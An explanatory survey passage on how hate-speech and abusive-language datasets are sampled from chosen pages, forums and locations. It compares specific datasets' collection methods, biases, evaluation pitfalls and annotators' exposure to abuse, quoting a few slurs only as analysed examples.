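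A single YouTube video is a narrower source than a page. For *Towards Accurate Detection of Offensive Language in Online Communication in Arabic*, Alakrot, Murray and Nikolov (2018) chose channels that post controversial footage of Arab celebrities, because such footage provokes some viewers into writing insults. From 150 videos they selected 9 with a large number of comments, assuming that more intense debates would contain more varied abuse. They collected 15,050 comments, about 1,700 per video, and at least two of the three annotators considered 39% of them offensive. The dataset therefore records in detail how viewers reacted to a handful of incidents.

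The detector that Alakrot and colleagues trained on these comments was 90% accurate, while one that calls every comment harmless would be 61% accurate. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. If they divided the comments at random, about 90% of the comments under each video were in the training data each time. The score would then measure how well the detector handles more comments under the same nine videos. Testing on each video after training on the other eight would measure how well it handles an unfamiliar celebrity.

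Researchers can also collect comments from chosen pages and then sample from that pool. Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, built the TiALD dataset in Tigrinya, which has about 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia. They first gathered 4.1 million comments from 52 popular YouTube channels covering news, music, education and other genres. They then drew up a short list of seed words, both derogatory and ordinary, and expanded it over three rounds to 8,728 words by adding words that people use in similar contexts. They picked 15,000 comments so that every word appeared at least twice, and added 5,000 random comments as a control group.

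Annotators labelled 13,717 comments from this pool and found 56% abusive, with 65.2% among the comments selected by word and 14.3% among the random ones. The lower figure is an estimate of the abusive share in popular channels without a word search, and the word list accounts for the increase above it. TiALD therefore has some of the skew of keyword sampling, but its list has thousands of words, including ordinary ones, so it should narrow the vocabulary much less than a list of slurs would.

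### Communities where abuse is ordinary talk

Most of what people write on a white-supremacist forum is not hate speech under a strict definition. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, randomly sampled posts from 22 Stormfront sub-forums, spread them evenly over sub-forums and users, and split them into sentences. They counted a sentence as hateful only if it deliberately attacked a group because of the group's identity. This excluded a request for Nazi speeches and music, as well as a declaration of hatred for the comedian Chris Rock, because he is an individual. Of 9,916 sentences, 1,119 (11%) were hateful. The posts averaged about two sentences each, so the share of posts with a hateful sentence could be as high as 23%.

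Hate was most common in the sub-forums on news, politics and philosophy and in those for Ireland, Britain and Canada. The sub-forums on homeschooling, social gatherings and youth issues had the most harmless sentences.

The even spread over users also protects the dataset from author bias. Its sentences come from 2,723 accounts, with fewer than four from each on average, and no account contributed notably more than the others. De Gibert and colleagues released a placeholder identifier for every user, so outsiders can check this. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a test of how closely each user's vocabulary aligns with chosen themes, used those identifiers to reconstruct users' histories and found that members leaned towards different themes.

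Researchers who want examples of one type of abuse can choose communities known for it. For *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (2021), Guest, Vidgen and colleagues started with 12 subreddits that earlier research had identified as misogynistic, such as r/TheRedPill. They added 22 that those subreddits' moderators recommended in their sidebars. Some of the additions discuss women without being misogynistic, including r/AskFeminists and a support group for people who have left r/TheRedPill. The team collected whole threads from the most popular posts each week for 11 weeks in 2020.

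Of the 6,383 posts and comments in the dataset, 8% were misogynistic. Only 35 of the 699 misogynistic labels were for personal attacks. Most of the others were for remarks that belittled women or for misogynistic terms, which fits a community that talks about women more than to them. A detector trained on this data sees few examples of the direct insults that women might receive in replies.

Other researchers look for communities that abuse many targets. For *Introducing CAD* (the Contextual Abuse Dataset), Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) began with 117 subreddits that other people had named as abusive. They removed those that had a clear political ideology, attacked only one group or had no recent activity, which left 16. They sampled threads from these, giving quieter subreddits more weight so that the busiest would not dominate, and limited the number of entries from each author.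 The dataset contains 1,394 posts and 23,762 comments by 11,122 users. About 19% of the labels were for abuse. Just over half of those were for attacks on an identity, such as race or gender, and the rest were for attacks on a chosen affiliation, such as a political party, or on an individual.

| Dataset | How the team chose the posts | Size | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Over 40 Facebook pages on Indian news and politics | about 21,000 comments | shown only as a chart |
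| Alakrot and colleagues | 9 YouTube videos with many comments | 15,050 comments | 39% offensive |
| Gaim and colleagues | 51 YouTube channels, then mostly selection by word | 13,717 comments | 56% abusive |
| de Gibert and colleagues | Random posts from 22 Stormfront sub-forums | 9,916 sentences | 11% hateful |
| Guest and colleagues | Popular threads from 34 chosen and 71 random subreddits | 6,383 posts and comments | 8% misogynistic |
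| Vidgen and colleagues | Sampled threads from 16 subreddits | 25,156 posts and comments | 19% of labels |

The datasets from hostile communities have lower shares of abusive text than the YouTube datasets, partly because "offensive" covers any insult, while "hateful" on Stormfront covers only attacks on groups. The unit of labelling matters too, because a long post can contain one hateful sentence and five harmless ones.

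Even where the share of hateful text is low, sampling from pages and forums saves researchers a lot of labelling. To find 1,000 hateful examples, they would need to label about 8,900 sentences from Stormfront, compared with roughly 345,000 tweets drawn at random.

Researchers also shouldn't use the forum as the label. Only 11% of the Stormfront sentences are abusive under de Gibert and colleagues' definition, so marking every sentence as abusive would make nearly nine in ten labels wrong. A detector trained on those labels would learn to recognise white nationalists, even when they discuss homeschooling. De Gibert and colleagues observe that almost every comment on the forum contains some hint of racism, so fewer labels would be wrong under a broader definition.

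### Judging a reply in its thread

Sampling a page or forum collects the conversation around each post, while a keyword search returns posts in isolation. Annotators for the Contextual Abuse Dataset read each Reddit thread in order and recorded whether they needed the earlier entries to choose a label. They did for 26% of the abusive labels, ranging from 24% for attacks on affiliations to 31% for attacks on individuals. Vidgen and colleagues describe two typical cases. One is a pronoun, such as "they", whose meaning depends on an earlier comment. The other is encouragement, such as "Go do it!", which is harmless alone but not as a reply to someone who wants to shoot members of some group.

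Annotators of the Stormfront sentences asked to see earlier posts for 23% of the hateful sentences and 8% of the harmless ones, usually because they didn't know the slang or couldn't tell who the target was. They asked less often as the work went on, presumably because they were learning the forum's language. Another 168 sentences were hateful only when read with the sentences around them, and got a separate label.

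Detectors do much worse on abuse that depends on the thread. Vidgen and colleagues trained BERT on entries without their threads. It found 60% of the identity-directed abuse that annotators could recognise from the entry alone, but 25% of the abuse that they could recognise only from the thread. The low figure is unsurprising because the detector couldn't see the threads that the annotators used, and it doesn't measure how much a detector would gain from reading them.

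Gaim and colleagues tested added context, but used information about the video, not the earlier comments. They tried two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Without worked examples in the prompt, the title and a description of the video raised macro F1 from 71% to 75% for GPT-4o and from 59% to 72% for Claude. With examples, GPT-4o gained about 2 points and Claude lost 1. A small model the team had trained on Tigrinya comments scored 87% without the video's title and 86% with it. Information about the video seems to help models with little exposure to the task, and to add little for a model already trained on thousands of comments from the same channels.

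Vidgen and colleagues point out that an annotator who misses abuse early in a thread will also miss the later entries that depend on it. Errors in a threaded dataset can therefore come in runs, whereas a mistake on one isolated post doesn't lead to others.

### Languages that people seldom use on Twitter

Sampling from pages lets researchers follow a language to the platform where people use it. Gaim and colleagues chose YouTube for TiALD, their Tigrinya dataset, partly because the site had a larger share of social media web traffic than Twitter between 2018 and early 2025, with 36% against 9% in Eritrea and 13% against 7% in Ethiopia. A Twitter-based collection covering 15 African languages has 5,072 tweets in Tigrinya, well under half the size of TiALD.

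Sampling from pages and forums doesn't require guessing the vocabulary, which helps most in languages that lack good lists of abusive words. Alakrot and colleagues note that earlier Arabic datasets were small and began with a few profane words. They hired annotators from three Arab countries because, as their companion paper *Dataset construction for the detection of anti-social behaviour in online communication* (2018) explains, dialects and ideas of what is offensive differ across the Arab world.

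The second step, choosing which of the collected comments to annotate, can still distort the language. About 64% of the Tigrinya comments that Gaim and colleagues gathered contained Tigrinya in Latin letters, with improvised spellings. The rest were in Ge'ez, the language's own script. In TiALD, the set chosen for annotation, 70% of the comments were in Ge'ez and 30% were in Latin letters or a mixture. So comments with improvised spelling are less than half as common in the detector's training data as they are on the channels.

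### Whose list of pages?

Researchers usually rely on others to identify abusive communities. Vidgen and colleagues took their 117 subreddits from four sources. Two came from r/AgainstHateSubreddits, a community that tracks and criticises other subreddits. These were a curated list of 21 subreddits and all 93 subreddits mentioned there during 2018. The other two sources were a list on a forum that mocks hostility to transgender people and an article in *Vice*.

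*The Peripatetic Hater* (2024), a study of how users move between hateful subreddits, compiled 168 of them from lists in earlier papers. Those papers had drawn on places like r/AgainstHateSubreddits, so the researchers searched that subreddit for further lists. Two datasets may therefore appear to confirm each other because both trace back to the same volunteers. Those volunteers are likely to notice large, openly hostile English-language communities, but unlikely to list abuse in a small hobby forum or in a language they don't read.

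Each filter also has a drawback. By excluding subreddits that attack one group, Vidgen and colleagues made it harder for a detector to treat one topic as a sign of abuse, but they left out the places with the most concentrated hostility. Guest and colleagues kept such places, so their dataset covers one topic. They also favored popular posts, which skews the dataset toward what members liked or argued about most.

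### When ordinary words become signals

De Gibert and colleagues scored each word by how strongly it was associated with hateful sentences. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word appears in a class with how often it appears overall:

PMI(word, class) = log (frequency of the word in the class ÷ frequency of the word overall)

The score is the word's PMI with the hateful class minus its PMI with the harmless class. The overall frequency cancels, which leaves:

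score = log (frequency in hateful sentences ÷ frequency in harmless sentences)

Words that are more frequent in hateful sentences have positive scores, and words that are more frequent in harmless ones have negative scores. Dehumanising words such as "ape", "scum" and "filthy" scored highest. Words for running a forum, such as "pm" (private message), "thread" and "join", scored among the lowest.

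Among two-word phrases, "white power", "white nationalism" and "pro white" were also near the bottom. Members use these phrases to state their politics, which did not count as attacking a group. A detector trained on Stormfront could therefore learn that "white power" signals a harmless sentence. On most other sites, a post containing it is probably much more likely than average to be hateful.

A community's main subject can become a signal of abuse in the same way. Guest and colleagues trained BERT on their subreddits and looked at its 86 false positives. Three were personal attacks that were not misogynistic, and the other 83 all mentioned women. One said that the manliest thing a man can do is marry the woman of his dreams. Another used "simp", a term in these communities for a man who cares too much about a woman, which the guidelines did not count as misogynistic. The team concluded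 that the detector associates talk about women too strongly with abuse of women. That is likely, but proving it would require knowing how many of the correctly classified harmless comments also mentioned women, and on subreddits like these many probably did.

The language of a post can predict its label. In Kumar and colleagues' data, most posts that mixed Hindi and English were aggressive, those in Hindi were evenly divided, and those in English were mostly not aggressive. Annotators were also told to mark anything in a third language, or anything they didn't understand, as not aggressive. A detector could raise its score by identifying the language, and would then treat mixing Hindi and English as a mild sign of aggression.

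### What moderators have already removed

A researcher who collects posts from a page gets only those that survived moderation. Suppose visitors leave 1,000 comments on a page, of which 80 are explicit abuse and 20 are implicit. Moderators delete 60 of the explicit comments and 2 of the implicit ones. A month later, the researcher finds 38 abusive comments among 938. Abuse has fallen from 10% to 4% of all comments, while the implicit share of that abuse has risen from 20% to 47%. This would be a fair sample of what later readers see, but a poor one for a detector that checks comments before they appear. In the terms used earlier, *s* is zero for every deleted post, so reweighting cannot recover them.

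The effect grows with time. Alakrot and colleagues collected their comments in July 2017 from videos that dated back to 2015, so channel owners had up to two years to remove comments. On Reddit, a notice replaces deleted text. Vidgen and colleagues left such entries out of their experiments because there was no text to classify.

Bans remove whole communities at once. Vidgen and colleagues note that Reddit had already banned many prolific abusive subreddits before their study, including r/coontown and r/BlackPeopleHate, so their 16 subreddits were ones Reddit still tolerated in 2019. This may be one reason severe abuse is rare in the dataset. Threats made up 1.1% of its identity-directed abuse, whereas violent hate speech made up about 9% of the hateful tweets in the 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues. The comparison is only suggestive, because the definitions differ and Vidgen and colleagues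 counted much subtle hostility.

Datasets that include everything from a cooperative host avoid the problem if the host also supplies the comments it deleted.

### Does adding other communities help?

A common remedy is to add posts from places not chosen for their abuse. Guest and colleagues worried that a detector trained only on suspected misogynistic communities would recognise only the forms of misogyny found there, so they included the most popular thread from each of 71 random subreddits. These threads made up 16% of the dataset.

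Their experiments can't show whether this worked, because they didn't train a detector without the random subreddits. The detector they did train had a precision of 38% and a recall of 50%, and most of its errors were false positives about women. Random threads probably help little here, because a popular thread about a video game or a recipe adds harmless posts but few that mention women, which are the ones the detector needs.

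Posts from matched communities, which discuss the same group without hostility, should be more useful. *A Web of Hate* (2017) compares hateful communities with support communities for the same target group and finds that they share much of their vocabulary, because they discuss similar topics with opposite intentions. Shared keywords don't help tell them apart, so a detector trained on both has to learn something other than the topic.

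Guest and colleagues also had some matched material, from r/AskFeminists and the support group for former members of r/TheRedPill. The false positives persisted, but the two communities together supplied only 376 entries. To test the remedy properly, researchers would train three detectors, one with no extra posts, one with random posts and one with matched posts, keeping the size of the training data and the share of abuse constant. They would then compare the detectors on communities absent from all the training data.

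### Testing on unseen communities

Vidgen and colleagues ran part of such a test. They kept each thread entirely within the training, development or test data, so that a detector couldn't benefit from vocabulary shared within a conversation. They also kept a few subreddits out of the training data, and found no clear difference between the detectors' performance on these subreddits and on the ones used in training.

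This result is much better than the large drops Arango and colleagues and Chaudhry and Lease found when they split the Waseem and Hovy dataset by author. Limiting each author's entries and mixing 16 communities probably helped. But the unseen subreddits came from the same site and lists and had passed the same filters, so they differed less from the training data than a Facebook page or a gaming forum would.

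The detectors' scores were also already low, so they had little room to fall. BERT's macro F1 was 0.455, compared with 0.18 for a system that labels everything neutral, and its F1 for identity-directed abuse was also 0.455. Vidgen and colleagues later corrected the categories of 95 entries, too few to change these scores much. A stronger detector might learn more of the habits of particular communities, and its score might then drop more on new ones. Holding out each of the 16 subreddits in turn and reporting a separate score for each would show whether any are unusually hard to learn from the others.

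## What does filtering posts by location select?

Filtering by location selects people who reveal where they are, or whose location a researcher can guess. It does little to raise the share of abuse, because people in any large area post mostly harmless things. Researchers use it mainly to choose whose language a dataset covers. For example, a platform's language label marks tweets from both Mexico City and Madrid as Spanish, but a location filter can separate them. How well it separates them depends on which location signal the researcher uses.

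### Coordinates and place tags

Until mid-2019, Twitter users could let the app attach their phone's latitude and longitude to a tweet. Huang and Carley (*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, 2019) collected 41 billion recent tweets from 20 million accounts and found coordinates on 0.55% of those tweets.

Many of these coordinates didn't come from a phone's positioning system. About a quarter of the tweets with coordinates came from Instagram, and another fifth came from Foursquare, an app for sharing which venue you're visiting. Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Changes in Twitter geolocations* that Instagram users can pick a place anywhere in the world, and Instagram sends Twitter a point within it, so someone at home in Leeds can post a holiday photo with coordinates in Bali.

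In June 2019 Twitter announced that it would stop letting users attach precise coordinates. Coordinates have since come mostly from other apps, above all Instagram. Kruspe and colleagues used software to detect place names in a week of tweets from August 2021. It found them in 79% of tweets with coordinates but in only about 6% of all tweets. A filter on coordinates therefore favours posts about being at a particular place, which probably contain less abuse than political arguments.

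Twitter kept the option to add a place tag, which is a named area that the user chooses from a list of nearby places. In Huang and Carley's collection, 1.76% of the tweets had a place tag but no coordinates. Five in six of these tags named a city, which is precise enough to tell one country from another.

The use of geotags (coordinates or place tags) varies widely between languages. Huang and Carley found them on 4.6% of Turkish tweets, 3.0% of English ones, 0.7% of Arabic ones and 0.14% of Korean ones. A researcher who collected only geotagged tweets would sample Turkish tweets at about 33 times the rate of Korean ones, regardless of how much abuse each language contained.

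### Profile locations and time zones

Twitter profiles have a free-text location field, where some users write "Planet Earth". More people fill it in than use geotags, but its meaning is less clear. Sloan and Morgan (2015), in *Who Tweets with Their Location?*, point out that a geotag shows where someone was when they posted, while a profile may name where they were born, work or feel they belong.

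Researchers use geocoding software, which matches text to a map, to turn the locations users enter in their profiles into countries. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, checked Google's geocoder on English, Arabic and Spanish profiles. It assigned a country to about two thirds of the distinct entries, and 92% to 96% of the assignments they checked were right. Of the unassigned entries they checked, 12% to 16% did identify a country, often through a flag emoji or a nickname such as "Down Under". They checked only 50 assigned and 50 unassigned entries per language, and could test whether the software had read an entry correctly but not whether the user lived there.

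In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues could assign a country to only about a quarter of Twitter users with the same geocoder, so they treated their samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya as a secondary check on the language samples, which cover all tweets.

Profile locations that the filter fails to match may also differ in style from the rest. In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) searched profiles for standard city names, and they note that this misses people who write "Pixburgh" for Pittsburgh or "ATL" for Atlanta. If those people also tweet more informally, the filter removes some of the slang and dialect that a detector needs to learn.

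Time zones are too coarse to help much. Colombia and Peru share a time zone and a language, so a researcher can't use either to separate Peruvian tweets from Colombian ones.

### Guessing the location

When users don't disclose their location, researchers can estimate it from what they write or whom they follow. Text-based methods use accounts whose location is known to learn which words people use in each place. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein tested this approach on the ten largest American metropolitan areas and found it most accurate for men over 40. Users who attach coordinates to their posts tend to write more, which makes them easier to locate, so tests on them probably overstate the method's accuracy for other users.

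Guessing location from text finds the people whose writing is most typical of a place. A dataset of "Mexican" tweets chosen this way would favour strongly regional wording and leave out Mexicans who write more neutral Spanish. A detector tested on it might appear to handle Mexican Spanish better or worse than it does in practice.

Network-based methods guess a user's location from friends whose locations are known, on the assumption that people live near their friends. Huang and Carley found that people who geotag tend to connect with others who do. Users who don't geotag, whose locations most need guessing, are therefore likely to have the fewest friends with known locations.

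In late 2025 X began showing on profiles the country or region where it considers an account to be based. The label doesn't rely on what users type, so it could cover people who don't share their location. But it can be wrong when a user travels or connects through a virtual private network in another country. Researchers would also need to collect the labels in bulk, and their access to platform data has shrunk.

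### Who shares a location

Few people geotag in any given month. Sloan and Morgan found that 41.6% of users in Twitter's 1% sample of tweets from April 2015 had location services switched on, but only 3.1% of those who posted original tweets had a geotagged tweet in the sample. Huang and Carley looked back through up to 3,200 tweets per account and found at least one geotag for 24% of users.

Researchers can use this gap to enlarge a located sample by finding an account's country from one geotagged tweet and then collecting the rest of its timeline. This reaches about a quarter of users instead of about 2% of tweets. In effect, it is user-based sampling with location as the criterion for choosing accounts. It favours prolific users, who have had more opportunities to geotag, and researchers should cap the number of posts per author, as with any set of chosen accounts.

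People who geotag also differ from other users. Malik, Lamba and colleagues (2015), in *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets*, assigned 2.6 million accounts with geotagged tweets to small census areas in the United States. They found more of these accounts in urban areas, near the coasts, and where incomes were higher or more residents were aged 18 to 29. They also found more in areas with larger Asian, Black or Hispanic populations, after allowing for the other factors. These results describe neighbourhoods, so they don't show that the people who geotagged were young, well paid or Black.

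Pavalanathan and Eisenstein estimated age and gender from first names, using American birth records. Users who attached coordinates were about two years younger on average than users located by their profiles, and 51.5% of them were women, compared with 49.3% of the profile group. The coordinate group also used regional non-standard words about one and a half times as often. A researcher collecting tweets from Atlanta would therefore get somewhat different language depending on which signal they used, and a detector's errors on informal or dialect writing would differ too.

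Sloan and Morgan found that people who geotag are slightly older than those who don't, with a mean age of 21.6 against 20.8. This doesn't contradict the American result, because they compared people who geotag with everyone else, while Pavalanathan and Eisenstein compared them with people who name a city in their profile. Sloan and Morgan could work out an age for only 0.2% of users.

The *s* defined earlier is zero for anyone who never reveals a location, so reweighting a location-filtered sample by age or region only adjusts the balance among people who do reveal one. It can't correct for the absence of abusive users who are more careful to hide where they are.

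### How few abusive posts remain

The share of tweets that are abusive and have a location is the share that have a location multiplied by the share that are abusive. The table starts with a million random tweets and uses the 0.29% prevalence of hate speech from the 2026 audit.

| Signal required | Share of tweets kept | Tweets left from 1,000,000 | Hateful tweets left | Tweets to collect for 1,000 hateful ones |
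|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 345,000 |
| Country from profile | about 25% | 250,000 | 725 | 1.4 million |
| Coordinates or place tag | 2.31% | 23,100 | 67 | 14.9 million |
| Coordinates | 0.55% | 5,500 | 16 | 62.7 million |

The calculation assumes that located tweets are hateful as often as other tweets, and that the quarter of users with a known country write a quarter of the tweets. The geotag shares are also slightly low because Huang and Carley counted retweets, which users can't geotag. Neither the assumptions nor the low shares change the order of magnitude.

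Researchers usually want tweets from one country, which reduces the numbers again. If a country supplies 5% of the tweets in its language, the 725 hateful tweets located by profile fall to about 36 and the 67 with a geotag to about three.

Filtering by location also does not reduce the labelling needed to find hateful tweets. It removes harmless and hateful tweets in equal proportion, so annotators would still have to read about 345,000 tweets with a location to find 1,000 hateful ones. Researchers therefore usually combine the filter with a word search. The resulting dataset lacks both abuse that contains none of the search words and posts by people who hide their location.

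Wong (2025), in *Stronger Together*, used tweets selected by location without a keyword search. The sample contained 10,000 English tweets a month from New Zealand and the same number from the United States, all posted within 50 km of chosen points between June 2018 and May 2023. A detector trained on the 2017 keyword dataset by Davidson and colleagues flagged none of them as hate speech. At the 0.19% prevalence that the 2026 audit found for English, each country's 600,000 tweets would have contained about 1,100 hateful ones. New Zealand English can't explain the failure, because the detector also flagged none of the American tweets. Hate speech made up only 5.8% of the detector's training data, and the detector had performed poorly on that class in testing.

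Wong then trained the model on 50,000 unlabelled New Zealand tweets before training it on the same labelled data. On a larger New Zealand sample, the new detector flagged 2,772 tweets from the five years as hate speech. Nobody labelled those tweets by hand, so the number could include many false alarms.

### Place, variety and politics

Researchers usually filter by location to approximate something else, such as posts from people living under a country's laws, posts in a particular variety of a language, or posts about a country's politics. The same posts often meet all three criteria, but some meet only one or two. The table shows how a filter for coordinates in Mexico would treat posts by four invented authors.

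| Author | Where they are | Variety they write | Politics they discuss | Does the filter keep the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resident of Puebla on a Mexican election | Mexico | Mexican Spanish | Mexican | Yes |
| A Mexican emigrant in Chicago on the same election | United States | Mexican Spanish | Mexican | No |
| A tourist from Seville in Cancún on Spain's government | Mexico | European Spanish | Spanish | Yes |
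| A resident of Puebla on an American election | Mexico | Mexican Spanish | American | Yes |

For a detector of abuse in Mexican Spanish, the filter is wrong to drop the emigrant and keep the tourist. For a study of abuse in Mexican elections, it gets the last post wrong too. A filter on profile location might keep the emigrant, who may still list Puebla, and would probably drop the tourist, who is unlikely to have changed their profile for a holiday.

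Filtering by location picks up many travellers. In the data that Malik and colleagues collected over three months in 2013, the American census areas with the most geotagging accounts were the Las Vegas Strip, with 28,280, and Los Angeles airport, with 23,100. They assigned each account to the area where it geotagged most often. This works for Americans on holiday within the country, but it still counts visitors from abroad as American, because the collection contains none of the tweets they sent from home.

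When a language is spoken in many countries, knowing where a post was written can change its label. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. Annotators who know that a tweet came from Karachi can label it correctly. But a Pakistani student in Bradford may use the word neutrally while a neighbour uses it as an insult. To tell those tweets apart, annotators need to know something about the author or the conversation.

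Political arguments may spread between countries even more easily. Wong found that the monthly rates of offensive language in New Zealand and the United States were correlated (0.60), and both peaked in June 2020. People in the two countries may have been arguing about the same events. However, both rates also declined over the five years, which alone would produce some correlation, and the same detector measured both, so its errors could have added to the correlation.

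Researchers who want posts that reflect a country's vocabulary or politics can search for words specific to that country. Arango Monnar and colleagues used Chilean Spanish keywords for a dataset published in 2022. Such a search finds posts by Chileans abroad and by people who don't share their location, but it misses posts that contain none of the keywords. To tie a dataset to a place, Tonneau and colleagues recommend either using local search words or restricting users' location, but the two methods collect posts from different people.

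### The five geolocated datasets

For four of the five datasets that Wang and colleagues list under geolocation, a language label alone would be too broad.

MEX-A3T (2018), a shared task that included detecting aggressive tweets, and HOMO-MEX (2023), a collection on hostility to LGBT+ people, are both in Mexican Spanish. A location filter separates Mexican tweets from those written in Spain or elsewhere in Latin America. Castillo-López and colleagues (2023) also needed to know the variety of each tweet, because they studied how well detectors transfer between varieties of Spanish. They discuss the verb *fregar*, which can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador.

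Mathur and colleagues (2018) collected tweets in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Labels that assign each tweet a single language don't isolate Hinglish, and a search of all tweets labelled English would return mostly tweets from other countries. Limiting the search to places where people write Hinglish makes it much narrower.

The Dutch Abusive Language Corpus, or DALC (2021), is the exception. Most Dutch speakers live in the Netherlands or Belgium, so a post's language already indicates its region fairly well, and a location filter could do little more than separate those two countries or areas within them. Wang and colleagues also list DALC under keyword and user-based sampling, so location was one of three methods.

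All five datasets except HOMO-MEX also used keyword sampling. A test on MEX-A3T, for instance, measures how well a detector handles Mexican tweets that matched the search, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle everything Mexicans post.

The survey probably undercounts the use of location. Ahmad and colleagues published a large Arabic dataset in 2023 that focused on users with a location in Jordan, and it isn't among the 135 the survey covers.

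### Which countries stand behind a language

Most datasets don't filter by location, but their posts still come from particular places. Tonneau and colleagues used geotags and profile locations to trace English, Arabic and Spanish tweets in hate speech datasets to their authors' countries. They compared the distribution of those countries with that of Facebook and Instagram users, as a stand-in for social media users generally, and with that of all speakers of each language.

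| Language | Countries that supply most authors | Examples of under-represented countries |
|---|---|---|
| English | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

The countries with too few authors are generally poorer than those with too many. A detector trained on this data is likely to learn less about local slurs and targets in the under-represented countries. Tonneau and colleagues mention the Fulani, an ethnic group that is an important target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain.

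The causes of the skew differ by language. In English, the number of authors from each country closely follows Twitter's own user base (a correlation of 0.99), so a good deal of the skew comes from the platform. The researchers still found large gaps between the two, which the correlation can hide because a few countries with very many users largely determine it. The correlation is 0.43 in Spanish and 0.21 in Arabic, mainly because dataset makers deliberately chose a country. Chile is prominent because of the Chilean keywords, and Jordan largely because of the dataset by Ahmad and colleagues.

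The method probably exaggerates Jordan's share. Tonneau and colleagues could count only tweets whose authors had a detectable location, so a dataset that selected users by location would lose hardly any tweets, while other Arabic datasets would lose many. They found a country for 52% of the posts in the surveyed Arabic datasets and 27% in the Spanish ones, but only 8% in the English ones, so the English country ranking depends on a small group of posts that may not resemble the rest.

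Dataset makers could resolve much of this by stating where their posts came from. None of the English datasets in the survey gives the origin of both its tweets and its annotators. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets do, and in those the two origins match at least partly. Leaving out either origin can hide a mismatch. For example, Tonneau and colleagues note that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the English tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset were in Venezuela.

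Tonneau and colleagues also compared 75 datasets in eight languages and found that the share in English fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues looked for the same decline in their 135 datasets, but the English share was stable across all years with more than three datasets. They suggest the two surveys' different scopes and search methods may explain the disagreement.

The way of counting may also explain the fall in English's share. The 39% for 2023 is also the English share of all 75 datasets, which suggests that Tonneau and colleagues plotted a cumulative share. A cumulative share that starts at 100%, when English had the only datasets, can only fall as other languages appear, even if English's share of new datasets stays constant afterwards. The surveys nearly agree on the current level, since 55 of the 135 datasets (41%) that Wang and colleagues found include English.

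## How much abuse do annotators read under each method?

Researchers sample where abuse is common to avoid labelling thousands of harmless posts, so their annotators spend more time reading abuse. At the 0.29% prevalence the 2026 audit estimated, an annotator would read about 29 hateful tweets in a random sample of 10,000. In 10,000 comments like those in Gaim and colleagues' Tigrinya dataset, 56% of which are abusive, the annotator would read about 5,600 abusive comments.

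That ratio of nearly 200 to 1 overstates the effect of sampling, because the audit counted only hate speech while Gaim and colleagues counted abuse in general. Comparisons within one study are fairer. In Founta and colleagues' data, the abusive share was about 12 times as high in the boosted sample as in the random one. In the Tigrinya data, comments selected by word were less than five times as likely to be abusive as random comments from the same channels.

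The table assumes that an annotator reads 100 posts an hour.

| Method | Collection | What counts | Abusive share | Abusive posts in 10,000 | Hours to read 1,000 abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tweets, September 2022 | Hate speech | 0.29% | 29 | 3,450 |
| Random | Tweets, spring 2017 | Abuse, including profanity | 4% | 400 | 250 |
| Keyword | Founta and colleagues' boosted tweets | Abuse, including profanity | almost 50% | almost 5,000 | just over 20 |
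| User-based | GermEval 2018 | Offence, including profanity | 34% | 3,400 | 29 |
| Page-based | Stormfront sentences | Hate speech | 11.3% | 1,130 | 89 |
| Page-based, then mostly by word | Tigrinya YouTube comments | Abuse in general | 56% | 5,600 | 18 |

Location-based sampling has no row because a location filter leaves the abusive share roughly as it was.

If researchers want a fixed number of abusive posts, the sampling method changes how quickly annotators read them, but not how many they read in total. One annotator would get through 1,000 abusive posts in about 18 hours of work on Tigrinya comments, or in nearly two years of full-time work on random tweets.

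Two real projects show the difference on a smaller scale. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues had each annotator label 20,000 random tweets. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, that is about 140 hateful tweets each, or fewer than one an hour at the assumed speed of 100 posts an hour. For the Contextual Abuse Dataset, Vidgen and colleagues employed 12 annotators for 10 to 20 hours a week over 12 weeks, and two of them labelled each entry. If they shared the work equally, each read roughly 850 abusive entries, or between four and seven an hour. These annotators worked far more slowly than the assumed speed because they read whole threads, highlighted the abusive passages and discussed every disagreement.

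### One author, one forum, one's own country

The same number of abusive posts may affect annotators differently depending on where the posts come from. None of the studies below compared sampling methods, so the claims that follow about the effect on annotators are inferences.

With user-based sampling, annotators may read one hostile person's posts in sequence. Klubička and Fernández traced 1,927 racist tweets to a single account, most of them hostile to Islam. At 100 tweets an hour, an annotator would take about 19 hours to read them. Researchers can avoid this by mixing posts from different users, unless annotators need to see the surrounding posts to understand each one.

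Threads from a hostile forum can't be shuffled in the same way, because the abuse often depends on earlier entries. Annotators also read a conversation in which hardly anyone objects. The Contextual Abuse Dataset has one label for counter speech (a reply that challenges abuse) for every 24 labels for abuse. Guest and colleagues recorded 10 counter-speech labels and 699 for misogyny, although they applied a strict definition. But much of the abuse on these forums is mild in tone. Vidgen and colleagues classed 58% of attacks on identities as subtle animosity.

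Datasets tied to a place need annotators who know the place, and some of them will belong to the groups under attack. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, recruited annotators who knew each country and its languages. The researchers warned them about the content and did not require them to disclose their own experience of gender-based harm. An annotator labelling the 20,000 Indian tweets in *HateDay* would read about 340 hateful ones. About 140 of these are about religion, and most of those are hostile to Muslims, so a Muslim annotator would be reading attacks on their own community. An annotator of the Kenyan tweets would read about 40 hateful ones, none of them about religion.

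### What studies of harm have found

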